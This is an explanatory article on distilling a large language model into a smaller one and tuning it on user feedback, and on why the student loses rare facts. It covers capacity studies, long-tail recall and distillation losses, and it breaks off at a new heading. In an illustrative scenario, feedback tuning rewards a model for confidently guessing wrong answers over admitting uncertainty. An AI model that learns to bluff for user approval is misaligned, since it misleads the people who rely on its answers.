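# What is lost when a large language model is distilled into a smaller one and tuned on user feedback

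## What distillation and feedback tuning do

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model to imitate another, usually a small model to imitate a large one. Researchers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. Feedback tuning is further training, after release, that uses users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down, an edit, a complaint or a repeated request. A model that has gone through both is cheap to run and can come close to its teacher on well-known tests, but it usually stores fewer facts. The missing facts are mostly ones that few people write about. Some of that loss follows from the model's small size. Some may come from the way the developer trained it, and separating the two causes takes care.

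### How a language model works

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is normally one token, while an unusual surname may take several. Given some text, the model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. These estimates are called next-token probabilities. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in sentences. After the words "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", BERT assigns high probabilities to "day" and "life" and much lower ones to many other sensible words, including "future" and "story". A chatbot writes by using these probabilities to choose one token, adding it to the text and computing new probabilities.

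The model calculates the probabilities using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters. Everything a model can recall without looking it up is stored in them, but not as a table of facts that a developer could check for gaps or copy line by line into a smaller model.

Most training consists of next-token prediction. The model assigns probabilities to the next token in a piece of real text and incurs a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. For example, if "the 2009 prize went to Barack" is followed by "Obama", the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave "Obama" a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. A fact that appears in thousands of documents leads to thousands of these adjustments.

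Developers train a language model in stages. The first, pre-training, uses a very large and varied collection of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller, curated collection with many examples of what the developer wants the model to do well. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) took a one-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more, or 1.5 per cent as many. Post-training then turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people or automatic checks approve.

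### Why developers make small models

Larger models cost more to run. A conventional model uses all its parameters to compute each token it writes, and the computer has to keep them in fast memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, more than most graphics chips can hold. Eight billion take up 16 gigabytes, which a well-equipped laptop can handle.

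Sanh and colleagues distilled BERT, which has 110 million parameters, into DistilBERT, which has 66 million. On an ordinary processor, DistilBERT finished a test in 410 seconds that took BERT 668. In a question-answering app on an iPhone 7 Plus, it ran 71 per cent faster than BERT and took up 207 megabytes. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, adds that an organisation can run a small model on its own machines, which helps with privacy and security, and can update it more easily.

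Distillation trains a small model, the student, with help from a larger one, the teacher. Developers expect the student to turn out better than it would if trained on text alone, because real text shows only the token that came next, while the teacher gives a probability for every alternative. The student can learn to copy those probabilities or the text that the teacher writes. In on-policy distillation, which *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) covers, the student writes and the teacher guides it.

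In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil showed how to compress a large group of models into a single small one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the approach its present name and a more general recipe. They noted that a teacher's probabilities for wrong answers also carry information. For example, an image model is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely still to mistake it for a carrot. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the method to translation. They trained a student on sentences that the teacher had written, and it ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. DistilBERT (2019) had 40 per cent fewer parameters than BERT and kept 97 per cent of its average score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks.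 The loss was larger on one of the nine, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the score fell from 69.3 to 59.9.

### One model from training to revision

Suppose a developer has a 70-billion-parameter model that works well but costs too much to offer for free. The developer pre-trains an 8-billion-parameter student on general text. During mid-training, the larger model acts as the teacher and processes the same passages as the student, which learns both to predict the actual next token and to match the teacher's probabilities. In post-training, the student trains on the teacher's answers to a few hundred thousand requests. The developer then releases the student, which has about a ninth of the teacher's parameters and solves 76 per cent of a set of exam-style maths problems, compared with the teacher's 80 per cent.

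A user asks the student who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The teacher would have correctly named Michio Sugeno. The student names another computer scientist just as confidently, and the user, who can't tell the answer is wrong, gives it a thumbs up because it was quick and clear. A second user asks about another obscure prize, gets the reply "I'm not sure", and gives it a thumbs down. A third finds a mistake in the student's spreadsheet formula, complains, and gets a corrected one.

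After a few weeks, the developer has collected many such signals and tunes the student on them, using one of several methods that turn ratings into training examples. The new version writes better spreadsheet formulas. It may also guess more readily about prizewinners, because users approved when it guessed but not when it admitted it didn't know.

The story is invented, but the loop it describes is common practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as a stage of development in which developers collect and analyse user feedback after release and keep fine-tuning the model. They may also connect the model to databases of recent facts so that it doesn't have to rely on its parameters alone.

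The wrong answer about the award could have several causes, and it would look the same in each case. Eight billion parameters may have been too few to store the fact. The student might have learned it in mid-training if matching the teacher's probabilities had not moved its parameters in another direction. Or it might have learned the name and lost it during feedback tuning.

### Two comparisons

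Comparing the student with its teacher shows everything that was lost, whatever the cause. To find out how much distillation itself helped or hurt, researchers compare the student with a same-size baseline, a model of the same size trained on the same data without a teacher.

Suppose the imaginary developer trains such a baseline as well and gives all three models the maths problems and a set of questions about rarely mentioned facts. The percentages of correct answers might look like this:

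| Model | Maths problems | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 70 billion parameters | 80 | 40 |
| Same-size baseline, 8 billion | 60 | 15 |
| Distilled student, 8 billion | 76 | 12 |

On rare facts the student is 28 points behind the teacher. The baseline is already 25 points behind, so distillation accounts for only 3 of the 28. On maths, distillation gained 16 points. If T, B and S stand for the scores of teacher, baseline and student, the sum is always the same:

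T − S = (T − B) + (B − S)

B − S is the amount lost by distilling, and it is negative when distilling helps. T − B only approximates the amount lost by using a smaller model, because a teacher has often had more training than the baseline, or different data.

In one experiment on recognising handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues compared a large network with a smaller one trained with and without distillation. The large network made 67 errors on the test images. The smaller network made 146 when it trained alone and 74 when it also trained to match the large network's probabilities. However, the large network was trained with several techniques that stop a model from memorising its training images, and the small network trained alone had none of them. Those techniques might have achieved some of the 72-error reduction without a teacher, so the experiment is better evidence that the student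 nearly matched its teacher than of how much distillation adds.

The design that He and colleagues used is cleaner. Their mid-training baseline and distilled students start from the same partly trained model and continue training on the same mixture of text. They differ only in the weight given to the teacher's probabilities, which is zero for the baseline.

Many distillation papers focus on how closely the student matches the teacher on one main score. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, objects that a match on that score does not establish a match on anything else, and lists coverage of rare cases among the abilities that can be lost unnoticed. The objection holds even if the student has lost nothing, because the main score could not establish that either.

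To isolate the effect of user feedback, which neither comparison does, a developer has to test the same student just before and just after the feedback tuning.

### Closed-book questions and niche knowledge

Researchers usually measure factual recall with closed-book question answering, in which the model has to answer from its own parameters, without any documents. Three question sets are common, and He and colleagues use all of them.

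- TriviaQA, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, consists of about 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts, for example which 1961 commando film took its inspiration from the Dodecanese Campaign (*The Guns of Navarone*).
- Natural Questions, from Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, consists of real, anonymised Google searches such as "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s".
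- SimpleQA, from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, consists of 4,326 short questions with a single undisputed answer each, all of which at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong while the question writers were at work.

TriviaQA and Natural Questions began as reading tests, and researchers made them closed-book by leaving out the documents. Both lean towards well-known subjects. For Natural Questions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept only searches that several people had made within a short time and that returned a Wikipedia page among the top five results. SimpleQA covers more obscure subjects. It also counts wrong answers separately from declined ones, which matters when a student model guesses instead of declining. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of its questions are faulty, for example because the wording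 is ambiguous or a second answer is also correct.

Niche knowledge, or long-tail knowledge, means facts that appear rarely in a model's training text. TriviaQA includes a question about which politician won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009. The answer is a common fact, repeated in newspapers, encyclopaedias and biographies of Barack Obama. SimpleQA includes a question about who won the Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. That fact is rare, and presumably appears in lists of recipients, accounts of Sugeno's career and few other places. A rare fact can be simple, such as the name of a village's last postmaster, which may appear only once. Technical facts can also be common, as the speed of light is.

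The count applies to one collection of text at one time. Wei and colleagues printed the Rosenblatt question and its answer as a sample in their paper, so the fact has probably become less rare since. None of the three question sets is sorted by such counts, so a low score on SimpleQA is only indirect evidence about rare facts. Some facts have a count of zero. Thinking Machines gives the example of a company's internal documents, and notes that a model that has never trained on them can only guess at their contents, however large it is.

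Skills seem to transfer from teacher to student more easily than isolated facts do, and an experiment by Hinton and colleagues suggests why. They removed every 3 from the student's training images, but the student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test once they had corrected a single parameter that made it too reluctant to answer "3". It had learned most of the shape from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, which were higher for "3" when a 2 looked like a 3. It is hard to see how a student could learn a prizewinner's name in this way. The winners in other years give no clue that Michio Sugeno won in 2010, so if that award never comes up in the student's training, the student has no chance to learn his name from the teacher.

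## How many facts fit in a smaller model, and which go first

A student model's size limits how many facts it can hold. Some researchers study this limit by training models on invented facts, so that they know exactly how much there is to store. Others test released models of many sizes on questions about real people, places and publications. Almost none of this work involves a teacher, so the losses it describes would also occur in a model of the same size trained without one.

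### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured knowledge in bits. One bit settles one yes-or-no question. If a museum could have opened in any year from 1500 to 2025, finding the right year takes about nine such questions, or 9 bits. In general, choosing among *D* equally likely values takes log₂ *D* bits, or about 30 for a nine-digit passport number.

Real text is of little use for this measurement because nobody knows how many bits of fact it contains. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore invented up to 20 million people. A program gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and described them in varied English sentences. The researchers trained models of standard designs from scratch on these biographies alone. They then measured how much probability each model gave to the correct values and calculated the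 smallest number of bits it must contain to predict that well. Dividing that number by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity in bits per parameter.

After enough training, the capacity was about 2 bits per parameter. This held for models of different depths and widths, from roughly a million to several hundred million parameters, and for long and short names and values. After some further training, the models could also use the stored facts to answer direct questions, such as when a given person was born.

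At 2 bits per parameter, a teacher with 70 billion parameters can store 140 billion bits and a student with 8 billion can store 16 billion. The student's 16 billion bits would cover about 1.8 billion museum openings, not counting the names of the museums. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could hold.

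Real models of that size fall far short of this, and the same experiments suggest why. The 2-bit figure applies when a model sees each fact about 1,000 times in training. At 100 times, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When the researchers kept to 100 times but added seven tokens of worthless text for every token of biography, the capacity for biographies fell by a further factor of 20. For the 8-billion-parameter student, that would mean about 400 million bits instead of 16 billion. Showing each biography 1,000 times, with the worthless text still included, reduced the factor to 1.3. Putting the same special token in front of every biography cut it from 20 to 2, presumably because the token set the useful text apart.

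Developers often shrink a small model further by storing each parameter in fewer bits, a step called quantisation. In these experiments, quantising to 8 bits lost no facts, but quantising to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. At 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter student would hold 5.6 billion bits of knowledge. A student with half as many parameters, stored in 8 bits each, would take up the same 4 gigabytes and hold 8 billion.

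Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the idea that a model's storage grows only in proportion to its size. They trained very small transformers, the standard design for language models, on random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France), and looked for the narrowest model that could recall every one. A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Across eleven collections of 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each equal increase in width multiplied the number of facts the model could hold by about the same factor. They attribute earlier, less favourable results to short training and poorly tuned training settings, and trained their own models on each fact up to 40,000 times.

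This does not mean that a small student can keep all of the larger model's facts. The slow-growing parameter count leaves out the table that holds a row of numbers for every person, place or relation, and that table grew with the number of facts. A fact that a model sees 40,000 times also isn't rare, and even in a test with uneven frequencies, the least common fact came up at least once in every training step. Whatever the training method, a parameter stored in 16 bits cannot hold more than 16 bits of information, so eight billion of them could hold at most 128 billion bits. That is less than the 140 billion bits that the larger model would hold at 2 bits per parameter.

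For a student that learns from ordinary text, the 2-bit figure is better treated as an optimistic limit than as a forecast.

### Recall in released models

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put 1,400 factual questions to 201 released models. (Li, who works at the company Pine AI, is not the Li who co-wrote the biography experiments.) The size of 93 of the models is known because their developers have published the parameters, and it ranges from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion. About 40 per cent of the questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ask for facts such as the year a bridge opened. Another quarter ask for a computer scientist's field of research and one related paper, system, institution or colleague.

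Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, using six reference models of increasing size. A question is in tier 3, for example, if the third reference model answered it correctly and the second did not. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six got wrong.

The share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase. The line accounted for 91 per cent of the variation among the 93 models. On that line, going from 70 billion parameters to 8 billion, a little less than a tenfold cut, lowers the share by about 15 points. The loss varies greatly between tiers. In the table below, the last column multiplies Li's slope for each tier by the size of that cut.

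| Tier | Smallest reference model to answer correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase in size | Points lost from 70 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 | 7 |
| 2 | 7.6 billion | 14.4 | 14 |
| 3 | 32 billion | 27.5 | 26 |
| 4 | 235 billion | 29.7 | 28 |
| 5 | about 1 trillion | 22.4 | 21 |
| 6 | undisclosed (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 7.7 | 7 |
| 7 | none | 2.2 | 2 |

Smaller models lose the most accuracy on the middle tiers. Nearly every model can answer the easiest questions and hardly any can answer the hardest, so size makes little difference at either end. The table's slopes are averages over the whole range of sizes. Tier 3 consists of questions that a 32-billion-parameter model could answer and a 7.6-billion one could not, so accuracy on it probably falls more steeply between 70 and 8 billion parameters than the table suggests.

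Sorting questions by which reference models can answer them partly guarantees that larger models will do better. Li also dropped about 15 per cent of the questions, those on which a smaller reference model had beaten a larger one. However, the reference models are only five of the 93 models, and leaving out each model in turn hardly changed the fit. SimpleQA, whose questions were not sorted this way, gives a similar result. Size accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the published scores of ten open models, although that is a small sample.

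In the first version of the study, Li also used the calculation in reverse to estimate the size of commercial models from their answers, and put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers then audited the work and found two main faults. First, they flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4 per cent) as ambiguous or wrong, nearly always because several researchers or places shared a name. Second, the code raised negative scores on a tier to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Such scores were possible because that version deducted marks for wrong answers, which penalised models that guessed a lot. With both faults corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion.

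Li conceded that the paper had been premature and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The figures above come from the revised study, which no longer deducts marks for wrong answers, leaves out 89 questions and gives wide ranges for undisclosed model sizes. The relationship between size and recall among models of known size still held after these changes.

The finding that matters most to someone planning a student also held up: newer models do not recall measurably more facts than older models of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, recall at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which Li could not distinguish from zero. Over a similar period, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that reward reasoning. The auditors tested the first version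 of the recall result by allowing for differences between vendors and between model families, dropping the reference models, and scoring the answers both ways. Recall stayed flat each time. Developers have learned to fit much more reasoning into a small model but not more facts, so they should not expect a newer training recipe to close the gap.

Models of the same size can still differ a good deal in how much they recall. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B recalled as much as a typical model about four times its size, while several of Alibaba's small Qwen models recalled about as much as models a third their size. Li attributes these differences to training data and post-training. Some of the variation reflects how willing a model is to answer rather than how much it has stored, because the scoring counts "I don't know" as wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51 per cent and its predecessor, Claude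 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73, but on tier 5 the newer model declined 85 per cent of the questions and the older one 15 per cent.

The number of facts a model can hold depends more on its total number of parameters than on how many it uses for each token. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token, which makes it faster. In Li's data, the total number of parameters accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in recall among such models, and the number in use for 41 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar with invented biographies. A model with 32 experts used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, but an ordinary model of the same total size held only 1.3 times as much. A student built this way could answer quickly and still hold many facts, but it would need as much computer memory as any other model with that many parameters.

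### Which facts a smaller model loses

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, had already linked how well a model recalls a fact to how often the fact appears in its training text. For each question in sets such as TriviaQA, they counted the pre-training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. Models were more accurate on questions with more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the relationship was causal. Among the models they tested, which had up to 176 billion parameters, larger ones did better on rare facts. But they estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text, and suggested retrieval instead.

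Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and rarity in one formula. They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from energy, with 8.6 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Software looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, journal and identifier with the records. Another model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Together these gave a quality score between 0 and 1. For 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

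quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of published works on the topic, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues do not give the unit of *P*, but it has to be billions. If *P* counted single parameters, the formula would give every model a score of almost 1 on every topic.

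For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with a million works, the first term is 1.48 × 1.845 = 2.73 and the second is 0.46 × 6 = 2.76. Adding them and subtracting 5.19 leaves 0.30, and σ(0.30) is about 0.57. The same calculation for a smaller model and a rarer topic gives the other scores:

| Works on the topic | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
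| 1,000,000 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 44 per cent |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 29 per cent |

The common topic loses more points than the rare one, 32 against 13, because the larger model scored higher on it to begin with. But the rare topic keeps a smaller share of the larger model's score. For even rarer topics, that share drops only a little further, to about a quarter. According to the formula, halving the model's size has about the same effect as moving to a topic with a tenth as many works.

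A separate check of the papers that models recalled correctly also found that the larger model's recall extended further into less-cited papers. The typical paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had 2,419 citations, while the typical one for Llama 3.1 405B had 806.

When small models ran out of real references, they usually kept filling the list. Llama 3.2 1B listed nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Qwen3 8B listed at least one first author named Smith on each of the 24 topics.

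The formula describes only one kind of fact, in English, and comes from a correlational study. The researchers could not inspect the training text, so they used the number of works on a topic to estimate how often the topic appears there, but a topic with more works also has more separate facts to learn. The two variables account for only 60 per cent of the variation. The formula predicts the same score for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but they averaged 0.32 and 0.05. One of the researchers co-founded the company behind the checking software. The other researchers compared the software with human judgements of 288 references, and it never passed an invented one.

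Extrapolation is riskier still. The largest model that Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on school dropout in rural areas. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on school dropout. The printed coefficients give about 33 trillion, presumably because of rounding. Either way, nobody will build a student model that large to cover topics like this one.

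Comparisons between released models cannot fully isolate the effect of size because the models differ in so many other ways. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) removed differences in training data by training eight models on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They used four designs, each in a small version of around 200 million parameters and a medium one of around 400 million. They estimated how often each fact came up by counting the sentences that named both its subject and its object, then gave the models a multiple-choice test. On facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, the medium version scored 2.4 to 3.7 points higher than the small one in all four designs. On more common facts, two of the medium versions did better than their small counterparts and two did worse. The training text cannot explain these differences because it was identical,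 but the gap in size was modest and the models were tiny by current standards.

Whether a model knows a fact depends on how often its training text states that fact, and a famous subject can have obscure details. Li grouped Wikidata subjects by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. For the most widely covered subjects, models correctly answered 73 per cent of questions about names but only 47 per cent of questions about founding or opening years. For the least covered, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. A well-known bridge comes up in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened. Models also did better than expected on the founding years of academic journals and worse than expected on those of towns. Li's explanation is that a town's founding date tends to appear in one passage about its history, while most mentions of the town concern weather, sport or transport.

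The same applies to people. Models recognised 7 per cent of the computer scientists with fewer than 100 citations and 59 per cent of those with more than 10,000. But they recognised at least 86 per cent of those who had a Wikipedia page or were connected with very popular software, whatever their citation count. A developer who tests a student model only on well-known names could therefore miss many of the details it has lost.

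### Why rare facts lose the competition

An 8-billion-parameter model can fail to learn an award winner's name even if it has room for more than Wikipedia. This seems to be because facts compete for parameters with everything else in the training text, and rare facts are the least likely to be learned.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed this competition first in a simple network that learns many tasks at once. The network has a fixed number of slots for features, which are internal signals that help it predict. A feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the most useful features and drops the rest.

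Suppose that one task makes up 95 per cent of the training examples and another 5 per cent, and that the features of each contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the common task's features have a usefulness of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with four slots uses all of them for the common task, though it could have learned the rare task if it had trained on nothing else. A network with five slots also has room for the rare task's best feature, which is more useful than the common task's fifth.

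The order of events in training also matters. An example of a rare task moves the parameters slightly in the right direction. In a large network, the common tasks are soon nearly solved, so their updates are weak and leave that change in place. In a small network, the common tasks still have errors to reduce, and their updates undo the change before the next rare example arrives. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for a while and then presenting all the missed examples together, which kept the total number the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task each time and then lost it, while wide ones kept part of it and built on that the next time.

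They then trained real language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, using the design and training pipeline of OLMo, an open family of models. They inserted two made-up tasks into the ordinary training text, one a comparison between tokens and the other a form of addition, at rates from about 1,000 examples per training batch down to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks from much rarer examples than smaller ones did. When the researchers kept the overall rate the same but left longer gaps between groups of examples, the models learned less.

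They also examined updates to the part of the network most involved in the comparison task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary text produced updates almost unrelated to the direction the task needed. In the 20-million-parameter model, the updates overlapped with that direction haphazardly, which is consistent with interference. The evidence is limited because both tasks follow rules that a model can work out, unlike the name of a prizewinner, and because 4 billion parameters is half the size of the 8-billion-parameter student. Huang and colleagues describe their account as one of several complementary explanations of why size helps.

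Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of different sizes on it. When the mixture was fixed, small models learned almost none of the biographies, but beyond a certain model size accuracy jumped to over 60 per cent. The share of biographies in the text had a similar threshold. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies made up 10 to 25 per cent of the text, and began to improve steadily only above 30 per cent.

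Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the text, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model until it had seen each one about 3,000 times, and its accuracy remained near zero. In the experiments on biographies alone, about 1,000 exposures were enough for a model to store 2 bits per parameter. The 70-million-parameter model did learn the biographies when they made up most of the text, so it had room for them.

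Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, so storing a fact is worthwhile only if it reduces the penalty more than using the same capacity for other text would. Suppose that the average penalty on web text falls with the model's capacity *M* as *A*·*M*^(−α), the kind of curve that researchers usually observe. One more unit of capacity used for web text then reduces the penalty by α*A*·*M*^(−α−1). The same unit used for a fact that makes up a share *f* of the text reduces it by about *f*, since it saves one bit each time the fact comes up. The best possible model of that size would therefore not store facts below a certain frequency, and this threshold is proportional to 1/*M*^(α+1).

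To measure the threshold, Gu and colleagues gave 100 groups of biographies different frequencies and found the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80 per cent. The measured exponent was 1.15, against a predicted 1.28. With an exponent of 1.15, a model with 8 billion parameters needs a fact to be about 12 times as frequent as a model with 70 billion does. If the larger model can learn a fact that appears once in ten million tokens, the smaller one needs it about once in 800,000. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model they trained had 6.9 billion parameters.

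A similar threshold appears with real facts. Gu and colleagues tested released Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, and estimated how common each fact was from the page views of related Wikipedia articles. In all three families, larger models reached 60 per cent accuracy on less popular subjects, though the slope of this trend differed between families. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, found the same pattern in another experiment with invented biographies. Their small models learned the most frequent facts but, even after thorough training, failed on those below a frequency threshold that depended on model size.

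All these models were trained by ordinary next-token prediction. Distilling from a teacher changes the student's updates, which could help or harm recall, but it does not give the student more parameters.

The threshold also means that a text mixture that works well for a large model can be a poor one for a small model. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture of nine-tenths general text and one-tenth real Wikipedia biographies. When they removed half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often to fill the same share, the model learned four times as many facts. If a developer trains both the student and its same-size baseline on a mixture that suited the teacher, both will miss facts that a better mixture could have taught them. Anyone comparing the teacher with the baseline would then attribute the whole loss to size, even though the mixture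 caused part of it.

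## Choosing what the student copies from the teacher

A developer who has settled the student's size and training text still has to choose what the student will copy. The student can train on the teacher's written answers, match the teacher's next-token probabilities on existing text, or write its own text and learn from the probability the teacher assigns to each token, which is called on-policy distillation. These options require different kinds of access to the teacher.

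| What the student copies | Who writes the text | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | The teacher | An interface that returns text |
| The teacher's probabilities | Usually people | The teacher model itself, and a vocabulary of tokens that both models share |
| The teacher's scores for the student's text | The student | The teacher's probability for any given token, and a shared vocabulary |

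Many developers use more than one, often starting with the written answers. In the formulas below, *t*(*v*) and *s*(*v*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *v* at one point in a text, and all logarithms are natural.

### Training on the teacher's answers

The developer sends a large set of questions to the teacher, saves the answers and trains the student on them as if they were ordinary text. If an answer consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

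loss = −Σᵢ log *s*(*y*ᵢ)

This is the ordinary next-token penalty, added up over the answer. The developer needs only the text, so the method works with commercial models whose owners keep the parameters private, and the two models can split words into tokens differently. Song and Zheng give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, whose developers used its step-by-step reasoning to train students with 1.5 to 70 billion.

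An answer contains only one token at each point, even when several were likely. Suppose the teacher gives "day" a probability of 0.6 and "life" 0.4. A thousand answers sampled from the teacher would contain "day" about 600 times and "life" about 400 times, so in the long run, as Thinking Machines points out, training on samples has the same objective as matching the probabilities. But if a question comes up only once, the student is trained on only one of the two words. In their translation work, Kim and Rush trained the student mainly on the teacher's most likely answer, which leaves out the alternatives altogether.

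Training a student on only the teacher's likeliest token at each point, instead of the full probabilities, can make the student's confidence misleading. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a large study by researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford. With longer training, students' confidence became a worse guide to how often they were right if they were trained on only the likeliest token, and a better one if they were trained on the full probabilities.

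Training on written answers also brings diminishing returns. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on answers to 400,000 prompts written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The student scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. Its score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and the company estimated that reaching 70 per cent would take about 2 million prompts. The student also copies the teacher's mistakes, because the loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true.

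### Matching probabilities on fixed text

Here both models process the same passage, and the student learns to give every possible next token the probability that the teacher gives it. A model computes these probabilities from a raw score *z*(*v*) for each token. Distillation can divide the scores by a number τ, the temperature, before converting them:

*t*_τ(*v*) = exp(*z*(*v*)/τ) / Σᵤ exp(*z*(*u*)/τ)

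At temperature τ = 1, these are the teacher's normal probabilities. A higher temperature brings them closer together. At τ = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. Hinton and colleagues used high temperatures to make the small probabilities large enough for the student to learn from.

The full loss mixes the teacher's signal with the actual next token *y* in the passage, using a weight α between 0 and 1:

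loss = (1 − α) · [−log *s*(*y*)] + α · τ² · Σᵥ *t*_τ(*v*) log(*t*_τ(*v*) / *s*_τ(*v*))

The factor τ² is there because a higher temperature shrinks the updates from the teacher by about the same factor. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance that α is supposed to set.

At τ = 1, the loss is lowest when the student's probability for each token is a weighted average of the teacher's probability and the value set by the text, which is 1 for the token that appears and 0 for every other token. Suppose a passage names Michio Sugeno as a prizewinner and the teacher gives the first token of his name a probability of 0.3. The student's target for that token is 1 with α = 0, 0.65 with α = 0.5, and 0.3 with α = 1. When the teacher is unsure of a fact that the text states, a high α teaches the student to be unsure too.

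Busbridge and colleagues tested many values of both settings on students with roughly 200 million to 3 billion parameters. A temperature of 1 worked best, and temperatures above 3 clearly harmed students, especially small ones. Their explanation is that an image usually has one correct label, while a sentence has many good continuations, so a language model's normal probabilities already contain the information that Hinton and colleagues had to bring out. The student's average penalty on web text hardly changed for α above 0.5, and a lower value helped only when the teacher was weak. They recommend α = 1 as a default.

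That advice is based on an average over ordinary web text, which would barely change if the student forgot a few thousand obscure names. He et al. looked at recall separately and found that distillation in mid-training favoured reasoning over factual recall.

Copying the teacher's probabilities gives the student far more information per token than copying its written answers, and developers already do it on a large scale. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's own models among the families in which distillation during pre-training gave better results than pre-training alone. This method takes more work to set up, because the developer has to run the teacher over every passage. The two models also need matching vocabularies. If one splits "Sugeno" into two tokens and the other into three, their probabilities refer to different tokens and the formula can't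 compare them directly.

### Forward and reverse KL

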